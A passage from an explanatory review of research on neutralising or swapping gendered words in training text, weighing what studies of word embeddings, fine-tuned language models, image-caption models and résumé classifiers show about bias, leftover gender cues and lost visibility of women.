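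The effect size rose for maths and for science. It can rise while the statistic falls because it also depends on the spread of the scores. For maths and arts, the statistic fell by 12% and the effect size rose by 10%, so the spread must have shrunk by about a fifth. The words had moved closer to neutral, but the gap between the maths words and the arts words had grown relative to the variation among them.

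The names test showed a fall even though the rewriter left names unchanged. "David" used to appear near "he" and "Rebekah" near "she", but in the neutralised text both appear near "they", which probably made the names more alike. If the corpus also tends to mention women's names alongside family words, the rewriting would not have changed that.

Gender also remained easy to recover from the embeddings. Bartl and Leavy took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original embeddings and trained a classifier to tell them apart. Its accuracy was 98% on the original embeddings and 96% on those from neutralised text. They also removed the gender direction from the finished embeddings, which brought four of the five gender statistics to zero, but the classifier then scored 100%.

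### Replacing names and kinship words too

A more thorough rewrite might remove more of this information. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Word Embeddings using Explicit Gender Free Corpus*, Hargrave replaced both members of 77 gendered pairs, including "mother" and "father", with one joint word per pair, and replaced 7,082 first names with a single neutral word. Hargrave then trained embeddings with GloVe, another older method, on original and altered versions of several Wikipedia samples of 500 million to a billion words.

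After training, "he" and "she" received identical embeddings except for one added number that marks gender. That number is zero for every word Hargrave had not replaced, so "nurse" is exactly as close to "he" as to "she". The method guarantees this result, so it is not evidence of what the embeddings learned from the text.

Hargrave took the 5,000 words that leaned most strongly towards one gender in the original embeddings, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them to predict which gender each word leaned towards, and tested it on the rest. Accuracy fell only from 100% with the original embeddings to 98–99% with embeddings trained on neutralised text. Words for typically male and typically female subjects still appear in different contexts, even when the same word replaces every "he" and "she".

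A simpler test sorts words into two clusters without any training. In three of five samples, the clusters' match with gender fell from 100% to about 70%, but this is weak evidence that stereotypes of women were reduced. Hargrave traced the fall to ships, which writers often call "she". In the original embeddings, "torpedoed" and "drydock" were among the most female words. Once "she" was removed, they formed a cluster of their own.

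Hargrave also compares the results with published figures for swapping. On a slightly different classifier test, accuracy was 96–97% after neutral replacement, 94% after adding a swapped copy of the text and 89% after swapping half the gendered words in place. Both swapping methods also swapped names. The lower accuracy after swapping suggests that it removes more gender information, but the experiments used different samples of Wikipedia.

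### Fine-tuning GPT-2, RoBERTa and PHI-1.5

Training a language model from scratch is expensive, so researchers often fine-tune an existing one, which means continuing its training on a small amount of text. Bartl and Leavy fine-tuned GPT-2 and RoBERTa (both 2019) and PHI-1.5 (2023) on 514,000 tokens from their corpus, keeping only lines in which they had replaced a word. They used two versions of this text, one with neutral nouns and one with neutral nouns and pronouns. They fine-tuned each model separately on each version, for either one or three passes through the text, which produced four fine-tuned models from each original.

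They scored the models on two sets of sentence pairs:

- CrowS-Pairs has 262 pairs about gender, such as "Women don't know how to drive" and "Men know how to drive". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the more stereotypical sentence, so 50 is ideal.
- RedditBias has 253 pairs about gender from Reddit, which differ in a word such as "mom" or "dad". It compares how predictable the model finds the two versions and gives a t-statistic. Negative values indicate stereotyping.

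| Model | CrowS-Pairs before | CrowS-Pairs after | RedditBias before | RedditBias after | Versions with worse RedditBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 56.9 | 54.2 to 55.0 | −1.28 | −2.01 to −0.77 | 3 of 4 |
| PHI-1.5 | 55.7 | 50.8 to 51.9 | −1.83 | −2.72 to −2.06 | 4 of 4 |
| RoBERTa | 60.2 | 49.0 to 56.3 | −0.50 | −2.62 to 0.22 | 3 of 4 |

All twelve fine-tuned versions did better on CrowS-Pairs, but ten of them did worse on RedditBias. Bartl and Leavy report that fine-tuning can reduce the bias RedditBias measures in GPT-2 and RoBERTa, but only the best version of each model improved. Every version of PHI-1.5, the newest model, did worse on RedditBias. PHI-1.5 also completed prompts about men and women with hurtful words more often after fine-tuning, while GPT-2 did so less often.

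Some improvements on CrowS-Pairs are small. GPT-2's best result changes the total by only seven pairs. RoBERTa's best result, a fall of 11 points, is harder to attribute to chance. Bartl and Leavy compare this fall with results from Thakur and colleagues (2023), who fine-tuned models on text with neutral words or with phrases naming both genders. The largest improvement Thakur and colleagues found on CrowS-Pairs was about 2.7%, for a smaller version of RoBERTa.

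Opposite changes can also offset each other in the total. After one training pass through the text with neutral nouns and pronouns, GPT-2 preferred the stereotypical sentence more often in stereotype pairs (58.9%, up from 53.5%) and less often in counter-stereotype pairs (49.5%, down from 62.1%). In CrowS-Pairs, the sentence that states the stereotype or counter-stereotype is usually about a woman. GPT-2 may therefore have come to prefer sentences about women regardless of what they said, which would be a change in representation more than in stereotyping.

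The biggest problem is that Bartl and Leavy did not fine-tune any model on the unaltered text. They compared the fine-tuned models with the same models before fine-tuning, so the changes could come from the neutral wording or just from half a million more tokens of training text. Fine-tuning the same models on the original lines would have settled this, and it would have taken fairly little computing time, since all their fine-tuning took 30 hours on one graphics processor.

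### What ordinary text can do to a bias score

The choice of training text can lower a bias score without any rewriting, as a Dutch experiment shows. In *Reducing Gender Bias in a Dutch Language Model through Counterfactual Data Substitution*, Nastas (2025) further trained BERTje, a small Dutch model, on 619 fantasy stories told by children. One copy of the model was trained on the original stories, and another on a version in which a program had swapped the gender of randomly chosen characters. Training on the original stories reduced bias in 62 of 100 test cases, a statistically significant result. Training on the swapped stories did not significantly reduce bias.

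*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) controls better for the effect of extra text. The study trained small models from scratch on about 100 million words. One corpus had gender-swapped sentences added, while the control corpus had the same number of randomly chosen sentences duplicated instead. Bias was measured as the average of scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, a similar test. Swapping clearly reduced bias, while duplication reduced it only slightly, and results were similar across four runs with different random starting points. This is good evidence that changing the gender of training text can change a model, although the text here was swapped rather than neutralised.

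The study also found that better language models tend to be more biased. The correlation between performance and bias was 0.75 for 16 standard models and 0.83 for nine small ones. If training on clumsily rewritten text makes a model worse at English, its bias score may fall for that reason alone. Bartl and Leavy did not test their fine-tuned models' general language ability, so a loss of that ability could explain part of the models' improvement on CrowS-Pairs.

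In another of the study's experiments, Llama-3.3-70B rewrote toxic sentences in the training text. This reduced bias surprisingly little, whereas deleting the sentences reduced it significantly. The researchers suggest that the model may have introduced its own style and biases into the corpus. A language model used to neutralise a corpus could also introduce its own style and biases.

### Deleting gendered words

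In *Gender Bias in BERT*, Jentzsch and Turan (2023) fine-tuned seven older models to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They trained them on original reviews, on reviews with gendered words deleted, and on a balanced set with a male and a female version of each review. They repeated the last two conditions with lists of 5, 17 and 341 word pairs. They then made a male and a female version of each test review and compared the models' ratings of the two versions, from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

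Of the 63 reported combinations, 57 showed a significant difference between the male and female versions. The male version got the better rating in 41 of these, and the female version in 16. The differences were tiny, mostly less than 0.01, but a large test set makes even differences this small significant.

Deleting gendered words had no consistent effect. With the longest word list, the average difference fell for four models and rose for three. For the standard BERT model, the difference was 0.0056 with the original reviews, 0.0060 after deletion and 0.0055 with balanced reviews. The choice of starting model had a much larger effect, so Jentzsch and Turan conclude that the bias comes mainly from the models' earlier training.

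This makes sense, because fine-tuning a model on text without "she" is unlikely to change what it already associates with the word. The same may be true of fine-tuning on neutralised text. Balanced text contains the gendered words in equal numbers and identical contexts. All five classifiers that the paper lists as having no significant bias were trained on balanced reviews. This suggests that swapping may work better, although the balanced sets were also twice as large.

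### Models that combine images and text

Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, applied neutral rewriting to image captions. Amend and colleagues (2021) had earlier found this a viable way to reduce gender bias in models that write captions. Cabello and colleagues tested it on three families of more general models, LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP, which date from 2019 to 2022. They trained each model for one more epoch (a full pass through the training data), replacing words such as "woman" with "person" and "sister" with "sibling". They raised the chance of a neutral caption from 15% at the start to 100% at the end so that the models would not suddenly forget what they had learned.

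As a control, the researchers trained the original models for an extra epoch on ordinary captions. The results showed that one version of LXMERT had improved at its tasks mainly because of the longer training, not the neutral wording. But the paper gives no bias figures for the control models, so it doesn't show how much of the change in bias came from longer training.

One result is close to a count of mentions. The researchers hid the gendered words in captions and asked LXMERT to fill them in. The original model chose a neutral word about 20% of the time, compared with about 37% for the model trained on neutral captions. An extra epoch of training on ordinary captions seems unlikely to have caused that increase. But the scoring counted every neutral answer as correct, which partly explains the new model's near-perfect accuracy.

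On another measure, neutral training may have had the opposite of its intended effect. Cabello and colleagues tested whether LXMERT exaggerated the links between gender and common objects in its training data. A score of zero means that the model reproduced the links, and a negative score means that it weakened them. After neutral training, the score on COCO photographs moved from −0.036 to −0.001. The original model had therefore weakened the links slightly, while the new one reproduced them almost exactly, though the researchers count this change as an improvement.

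They also report fairer performance on questions about photographs, measured by the gap between the best and worst of three groups of questions. This table shows the accuracy of the same version of LXMERT:

| Questions about | Original model | After neutral captions |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 77.5% | 79.6% |
| Women | 76.3% | 78.1% |
| People of unstated gender | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Gap between best and worst | 4.8 points | 1.5 points |

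The gap shrank because the model got better at questions about people of unstated gender. The difference between men and women grew slightly, from 1.2 to 1.5 points. Longer training could also have caused some of this change, since it was the main reason this version of LXMERT improved.

When Cabello and colleagues searched for photographs with neutral captions, most results showed people whose gender was unclear from the original captions. Among the rest, both the original models and those trained on neutralised text returned about twice as many images of men as of women, so neutral training did not noticeably change which gender the models retrieved. Part of this imbalance comes from the collection, whose validation set has 345 images labelled male and 207 labelled female, a ratio of 1.7.

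Training on neutralised text usually did little harm to performance. BLIP's accuracy on photograph questions, for example, went from 75.3% to 75.2%. But some scores fell. One version of ALBEF dropped from 82.4% to 52.3% on a test of reasoning about pairs of images, and the researchers could not explain the drop after fifteen attempts. They also cite Brandl and colleagues (2022), who found that neutral language in English, Danish and Swedish made text much less predictable to language models and severely reduced performance on some tasks. That seems to be mainly a problem for models that have seen few neutral pronouns, and training on neutralised text might reduce it.

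### Does model bias follow word frequency?

The case for neutralising or balancing a corpus rests on the assumption that a model's behaviour depends on how often its training text mentions each group. Esiobu and colleagues found no strong evidence that bias directly follows term frequency. They took published bias scores on gender, race, religion and age for two older chatbots, DialoGPT and BlenderBot 2, and compared them with how much the frequencies of descriptive terms on each subject varied in common training collections. The frequencies of age terms varied most, but BlenderBot 2 was least biased about age and most biased about gender.

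This comparison couldn't have shown much, because it has only four subjects and words like "old" and "white" often do not describe people. The two chatbots were also not trained on these collections, as Esiobu and colleagues acknowledge. The result is therefore a poor argument against rebalancing training text, and it doesn't support rebalancing either.

OLMo 3 allows a more direct comparison because its developers publish both its training data and the model after each stage of training. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked four successive versions for stories about people in 15 occupations, without stating a gender. They collected 2,400 stories from each version and used another language model to label the main character's gender. On other stories, whose prompts did state a gender, the labels were correct 90.5%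 of the time. About 16% of those stories contained no gendered pronouns, so counting pronouns would have missed them.

| Stage of training | Odds of a female character, relative to the base model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| Training on preferred answers | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 |
| Training on tasks with checkable answers | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 |

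If half of the base model's characters had been women, these odds would correspond to female shares of 70%, 73% and 76%. The fine-tuning data can't explain a shift this large, because it contains only 7.7% more female words than male ones (a female share of about 52%), and most of its mentions of the 15 occupations are male.

Some of the first increase may come from the prompts, because the base model can't follow instructions and so received a differently worded prompt. The intervals for the three later stages overlap a lot, so an overall rise is more certain than a rise at each stage. Stereotypes persisted throughout, with secretaries the most likely to be women and carpenters the least likely.

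Gadhia and colleagues also describe a study by Thaler and colleagues (2026), in which the base version of an earlier OLMo model exaggerated the links between gender and occupation in its training text. Later training on instructions partly reduced the differences in representation but left the stereotypes in place. Together, the two studies suggest that training text influences a model, but not in proportion to word counts. Later training stages can change the share of women so much that neutralising only the text for the first stage might have little visible effect on a finished chatbot.

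### Mentions in what the models write

None of the experiments with neutralised training text shows that the resulting models mention men and women more equally. WEAT, CrowS-Pairs, RedditBias and StereoSet measure association, and the film-review experiment measures a difference in ratings. Only the experiment by Cabello and colleagues comes close to counting mentions, through the words that LXMERT filled in and the images that the models retrieved. Gadhia and colleagues count male and female characters in generated stories, but they did not neutralise any training text.

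A direct test would be to train several models on each of three versions of a corpus (original, neutralised and swapped in place), have them all write stories from the same prompts, and count the male, female and neutral mentions. A model that reproduced the frequencies in Bartl and Leavy's neutralised corpus would write far fewer gendered words but still mention men nearly twice as often as women.

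## Checking for remaining gender cues and lost visibility

Counting male and female mentions can miss two problems with neutral rewriting. Readers and models may still infer someone's gender from the rest of the text, which defeats the purpose if the rewriting was meant to hide gender, as in hiring. They may also interpret the neutral words as referring to men, which can make women less visible even as the counts improve.

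### Early tests on biographies and résumés

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies of people in 28 occupations from Common Crawl. They deleted each person's first name and eleven gendered words, such as "she", "his" and "mr". They then trained classifiers to guess gender from 42,000 of these scrubbed biographies, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of 21 occupations so that a classifier could not succeed by guessing from occupation alone. A simple classifier that only checked which words were present was right 65.5% of the time, and a neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

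The words most useful to the network included "women", "husband" and "mother". The short deletion list did not cover these words, so some of the leak came from incomplete scrubbing. A longer list would help, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found too many words correlated with gender to feasibly delete them all.

They also trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation. With the gendered words left in, one classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set but 11.6% of those it recognised, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a smaller share of women than the field contains. Scrubbing those words reduced such gaps with little effect on overall accuracy, but the classifiers still tended to do worse on whichever gender was rarer in an occupation.

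Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, started with 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms. They paired men and women with similar experience, education and skills, which left 348,000 résumés, and then removed gender information in stages. A classifier's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen man's résumé as more male than a randomly chosen woman's, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

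| Résumés | Classifier | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All, nothing removed | Word-based | 0.88 |
| Matched, nothing removed | Word-based | 0.85 |
| Names and contact details removed | Word-based | 0.78 |
| Gendered words also removed | Word-based | 0.75 |
| Hobbies also removed | Word-based | 0.75 |
| Same text as the row above | Neural network | 0.82 |

The last two rows show why a weak classifier's failure to detect gender is poor evidence that gender is hidden. Some of the words the network used were again gendered terms, because the list of 29 words left out "his", "brother", "mom" and "actress". Others reflected facts about people's lives, such as "ballet" and "Wellesley", a women's college.

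Deleting the 10,000 most predictive words lowered the network's score to 0.72, and deleting 40,000 lowered it to 0.54. These scores may understate the gender cues that remained, because Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain the network on the stripped résumés, and retraining might have let it use other cues. Once the score fell below about 0.7, deletion also reduced the accuracy of a second model, trained to predict which applicants would get a callback.

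### Tests from 2026

More recent studies disagree about how much gender information remains, largely because they use different languages and kinds of text.

In *Beyond Surface Cues* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), twelve language models wrote stories and news articles about people in 18 occupations. The researchers deleted the main characters' names and the gendered terms on a list, then trained a classifier to guess the main character's gender. The classifier's scores are on the same scale as above.

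| Text | Full text | Names and gendered terms deleted |
|---|---|---|
| English stories | 0.999 | 0.634 |
| English news | 1.000 | 0.771 |
| Chinese stories | 0.994 | 0.674 |
| Chinese news | 0.988 | 0.646 |
| French stories | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| French news | 0.997 | 0.960 |

Deletion hid many of the gender cues in English and Chinese but almost none in French, where adjectives and participles still agree with the person's gender. Each row is based on only 200 texts, so the figures are uncertain (the interval for English stories is 0.56 to 0.71), but the contrast with French is far too large to be chance. Some of the remaining English cues may lie in the plot. In one pair of stories about children who want to be lawyers, the girl holds her trial in a treehouse at home and the boy holds his at a school careers day.

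Neutral words can still reveal gender. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from 30 real applicant profiles, each combined with 40 names, so the qualifications were identical for men and women. After removing the names and neutralising gendered nouns, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the text. It predicted the gender of the original name with 82.5% accuracy for GPT-4o-mini's résumés, 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's and 67.0% for Qwen3 8B's.

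The best clue to gender was "Fachkraft", a neutral word for a specialist, which all three models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to write "Fachmann", which the neutralising program changed to "Fach-mann/-frau", so this supposedly neutral form became a sign of a man. Changing "Fachmann" to "Fachkraft" would have removed this clue, but not Gemini's tendency to call men "Profi" ("pro"). The same could happen in English if a program changed "waitress" to "server" but left "waiter" alone, because "server" would then usually mean a woman.

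Hobbies and activities are another clue to gender. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, added details such as "building custom PCs" or "baking pastries" to otherwise identical Singaporean résumés without names. Language models then identified the intended gender with F1 scores from 0.911 to 0.980. For Gemini 3 Flash, the score was 0.472 without added details, 0.774 with languages and activities, and 0.980 with volunteering and hobbies as well. Human readers scored 0.96. The researchers deliberately chose stereotyped details, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to an estimate for ordinary résumés. The details also affected how 18 models scored the résumés. Résumés with male details ranked above those with female details in all four ethnic groups.

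Other results suggest weaker remaining gender cues than the reported accuracy implies. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) replaced male terms with female ones in 8,992 letters for applicants to an American medical training programme, so that every applicant became "she". They then trained three older models to guess each applicant's real gender. The best model was right 63% of the time, which the paper describes as well above chance, but always guessing "male" would have done better because 69% of the letters were about men. Averaging the model's accuracy on men (74%) and on women (40%) gives 57%, a weak signal.

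*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Serena A., 2026) gives an apparent counterexample. Five language models favoured female applicants in a test with Japanese résumés, and removing the name eliminated nearly all of this effect. Telling the models to ignore gender made no meaningful difference. However, the experiment compared the same résumés under male and female names, so little else in them could reveal gender. Real résumés by men and women differ in more than the name.

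### A simple check with a classifier

A team can run a similar test on its own rewritten text:

1. Record the gender of the main person in each document before rewriting, and choose equal numbers of men and women within each occupation or subject.
2. Set aside some documents for testing, and keep all documents about the same person, or from the same source, on one side of the split.
3. Train a classifier on the original text. It should be nearly perfect, and if it isn't, the test is too weak to detect what remains after rewriting.
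4. Train a new classifier of the same kind on the rewritten text, and again after every change to the rewriting program.
5. Report accuracy separately for men and women, along with the average of the two.
6. Read the words that helped the classifier most.

With 1,000 test documents, guessing will usually give an accuracy between 47% and 53%, so 55% would indicate a real but small leak. A simple classifier is easier to interpret but may miss clues, so it is worth trying a strong one too.

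The fix for a leak depends on its source. If the words that reveal gender are "husband" and "mom", the word list has gaps. If they are words the program inserted, such as "server", the replacements need to be more consistent. Words like "ballet" are part of what the document says about somebody, and deleting them makes sense only if hiding gender matters more than keeping that information. It might for résumé screening, but in a general training corpus, deleting such words would remove much of the information about people's lives to hide something that is usually not secret. Models trained on neutralised text can learn from these clues, which is probably one reason gender remained easy to recover from word embeddings.

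### Neutral words that people take as male

Hiding gender completely would not guarantee that readers imagine men and women equally often. In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) studied word embeddings from a web collection of more than 630 billion words. They compared 30 words for people in general, such as "someone" and "humanity", with 36 words for men and 38 for women. The general words appeared in contexts more like those of the words for men than those of the words for women. The effect size was 0.465, conventionally considered medium, compared with 1.24 in earlier work for the association of science with men and arts with women. The result was similar when they left out "man" and "he", which can also refer to people in general.

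Bailey and colleagues also found that words for men were about equally close to the personality traits people consider typical of men and those they consider typical of women, while words for women were closer to the traits considered typical of women. They see this as further evidence that English-language text treats men as the default person.

Embeddings describe how writers use words, but don't directly show what readers picture. *Reducing a Male Bias in Language?* (Lindqvist, Renström and Gustafsson Sendén, 2019) tested whether Swedish- and English-speaking participants took a job applicant of unstated gender for a man or a woman. When the text used established neutral wording, such as "the applicant" or "they", participants tended to assume the applicant was a man. Paired forms ("he/she") and newly created pronouns (Swedish "hen", English "ze") removed this bias. The finding is a problem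 for programs that rely on "they", although it concerns a single unknown person and may not apply to every use of the word.

Rewriting could even strengthen the association between neutral words and men that Bailey and colleagues measured. The program that replaces 95% of pronouns and job titles in the invented corpus turns 2,090 male mentions and 608 female ones into neutral words. About 77% of the new neutral mentions come from sentences about men, so "they" would appear mostly in those contexts in the rewritten training text. Repeating the embedding comparison before and after rewriting would show whether the association grows stronger.

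### Animal stories

Stories about talking animals show what models do when nothing in a prompt indicates gender. *Neutrality Bites* had six language models from 2024 and 2025 continue a short story opening in which an animal says it must go somewhere. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and the destination was a farm, kitchen, river or store. A program classified the main character by its pronouns.

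Of the 23,800 stories, 40.6% had a masculine main character and 2.2% a feminine one. The other 57.2% used neutral pronouns or only repeated the animal's name. The last column below is the feminine share of gendered main characters.

| Writer | Neutral or name only | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
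| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

The last row is from a survey of 1,327 readers of *The Pudding*, an online magazine, who continued nearly the same opening. The readers only wrote about the river, and in that setting the models' stories were 31.6% masculine and 2.8% feminine. People therefore created feminine characters about five times as often as models did, and masculine ones slightly more often too. According to the paper, models were six times less likely than people to create a feminine character, but that comparison is less fair because it isn't limited to the river.

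The paper argues that relying on neutrality can make the bias worse by nearly erasing feminine characters. The figures support a narrower conclusion, that a high proportion of neutral characters can hide a strong masculine lean among the rest, but they don't show that neutrality causes the lean. The most neutral model, OLMo 3, had the highest feminine share of gendered characters, and GPT-5.1, the least neutral, had one of the lowest. Testing for a causal effect would require changing how neutral a single model is and seeing what happens to the feminine characters.

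The neutral stories also added little non-binary representation. Most neutral pronouns were "it", and only two stories used "they" for a single animal.

### Neutrality or visibility

The best argument for neutral language is that it avoids unnecessary guesses. When an applicant's gender is unknown, "he" or "she" may be wrong, and "he or she" is wrong for someone who is neither. Neutral language also drops irrelevant distinctions, such as the one between "chairman" and "chairwoman". Bartl and Leavy expect models trained on text that includes only two genders to default to those two and so misrepresent non-binary people.

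French writers who want to make women visible can combine both endings, as in "un·e professeur·e" ("a teacher"), but Doyen and Todirascu say that French speakers tend to find neutral wording less contentious because it needs no unusual spelling or punctuation. They also cite research in which people still thought of men after being told that a masculine form was meant to include everyone, which is a reason to replace masculine generics whichever alternative a writer prefers.

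The argument for naming women is that readers may not imagine them otherwise. "Women and men worked in the mine" makes clear that women were there, whereas "people worked in the mine" lets readers assume that the miners were all men. Naming women can matter to other readers as well as to women, because it presents women's participation as normal. Alexander and colleagues add that removing every sign of gender from an application treats identity as something to switch off, and can hide important experiences. A letter that praises a doctor for founding a network for women surgeons would leave out part of the achievement if it mentioned only "a network for surgeons".

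Naming gender explicitly also has drawbacks. Paired forms leave out non-binary people, and labels such as "female engineer" can suggest that engineers are normally men. The choice therefore depends on what the writer knows. Neutral wording suits an applicant whose gender is unknown, while "she" is accurate for a known woman and keeps her visible. For a mixed group, a writer can name the genders present ("women, men and non-binary people") when their presence is relevant.

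Neutralising everyone's pronouns has both benefits and drawbacks for non-binary people. It gives models many more examples of singular "they", and Bartl and Leavy cite a study by Lund and colleagues (2023) in which training on such examples reduced gender bias in a grammar-correction system. But if the text calls everyone "they", the pronoun no longer shows that a particular person is non-binary. Neutralising pronouns also overrides the stated pronouns of trans men and women, for whom "he" or "she" may matter a great deal.

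### Facts that disappear

Sometimes gender is the information. These invented sentences show what a program would do if it replaced "men" and "women" with "people", as Smith and colleagues did in image captions:

| Original | Fully neutral version | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 300 men and 40 women, and 12 of the women had side effects. | The trial enrolled 340 people, and 12 of the people had side effects. | Nobody can see that women had side effects or that the trial included few of them. |
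| Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893. | People in New Zealand won the vote in 1893. | Men could already vote. |
| She was the first woman to captain the ferry. | They were the first person to captain the ferry. | The sentence is now false. |

In the medical example, the rewriting hides an imbalance that a reader might want to correct. In the historical examples, it removes evidence that institutions treated men and women differently. A model trained on such text could learn that everyone gained the vote at the same time.

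"They" can also obscure how many people were involved. In one of Bartl and Leavy's examples, "He told newsmen" becomes "They told reporters". Changing "newsmen" to "reporters" is an improvement, but one man's statement could now seem to come from several people. In news, the number of sources affects how much readers should trust a claim. A program could reduce the ambiguity by repeating a name or role ("the officer told reporters"), but only if it correctly identified who "he" was.

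### Rewriting only where gender is unknown or irrelevant

An obvious compromise is to neutralise masculine generics and gendered job titles, and keep "he" and "she" for people whose gender the text establishes. Applied to the earlier paragraph about the harbour board, it gives:

> Mrs. Alvarez is the chairperson of the harbour board. Her brother David was a firefighter until he hurt his back, and now he runs the ferry office. She says that every captain must know their own boat and that the sea was here before humankind.

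The selective version makes it clear again whose back was bad and who made the remark about captains. It has three female mentions and five male ones, compared with four and eight in the original, so the female share rises from 33% to 38%. Rewriting all the pronouns left the share at 33%. The selective version does better here because all the generics were male.

Selective rewriting would help less in most corpora. Suppose 10% of the 3,000 male mentions in the invented corpus are generic and none of the 1,000 female ones are. Neutralising the generics leaves 2,700 male mentions, so the ratio of male to female mentions falls only from 3.0 to 2.7. To reach parity, two-thirds of the male mentions would have to be generic, which is unlikely when most uses of "he" refer to actual men. Selective rewriting keeps the text factually accurate, but closing the gap would take more text about women.

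"Unknown" is also hard to define. No prompt in the animal-story experiment gave the bear a gender, but the bear had one in the finished story once a model had written "he". A program given only the stories would treat the gender as known and keep all 9,673 masculine main characters. Swapping genders suits these stories better. Making half of the 10,186 gendered characters feminine would give 5,093 feminine and 5,093 masculine characters without changing any fact about a real person. A team could also make some of the characters non-binary.

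Whether gender is irrelevant is also a matter of judgement. A surgeon's gender doesn't affect how to remove an appendix, so a strict editor might change "she" to "they" in a report of the operation. But if the surgeon is one of the few women in the corpus, that edit removes a mention that goes against the stereotype. It is safer to apply the relevance test to job titles and generic words than to the pronouns of known people.

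A program would also misclassify some pronouns as generic or specific, and these errors could affect men and women differently. For example, it might treat "the nurse … she" as generic and "the surgeon … he" as a reference to a real man. When the classification is uncertain, keeping the original wording is the better default for text about real people, because a wrong change can remove a fact that can't be recovered from the rewritten corpus.
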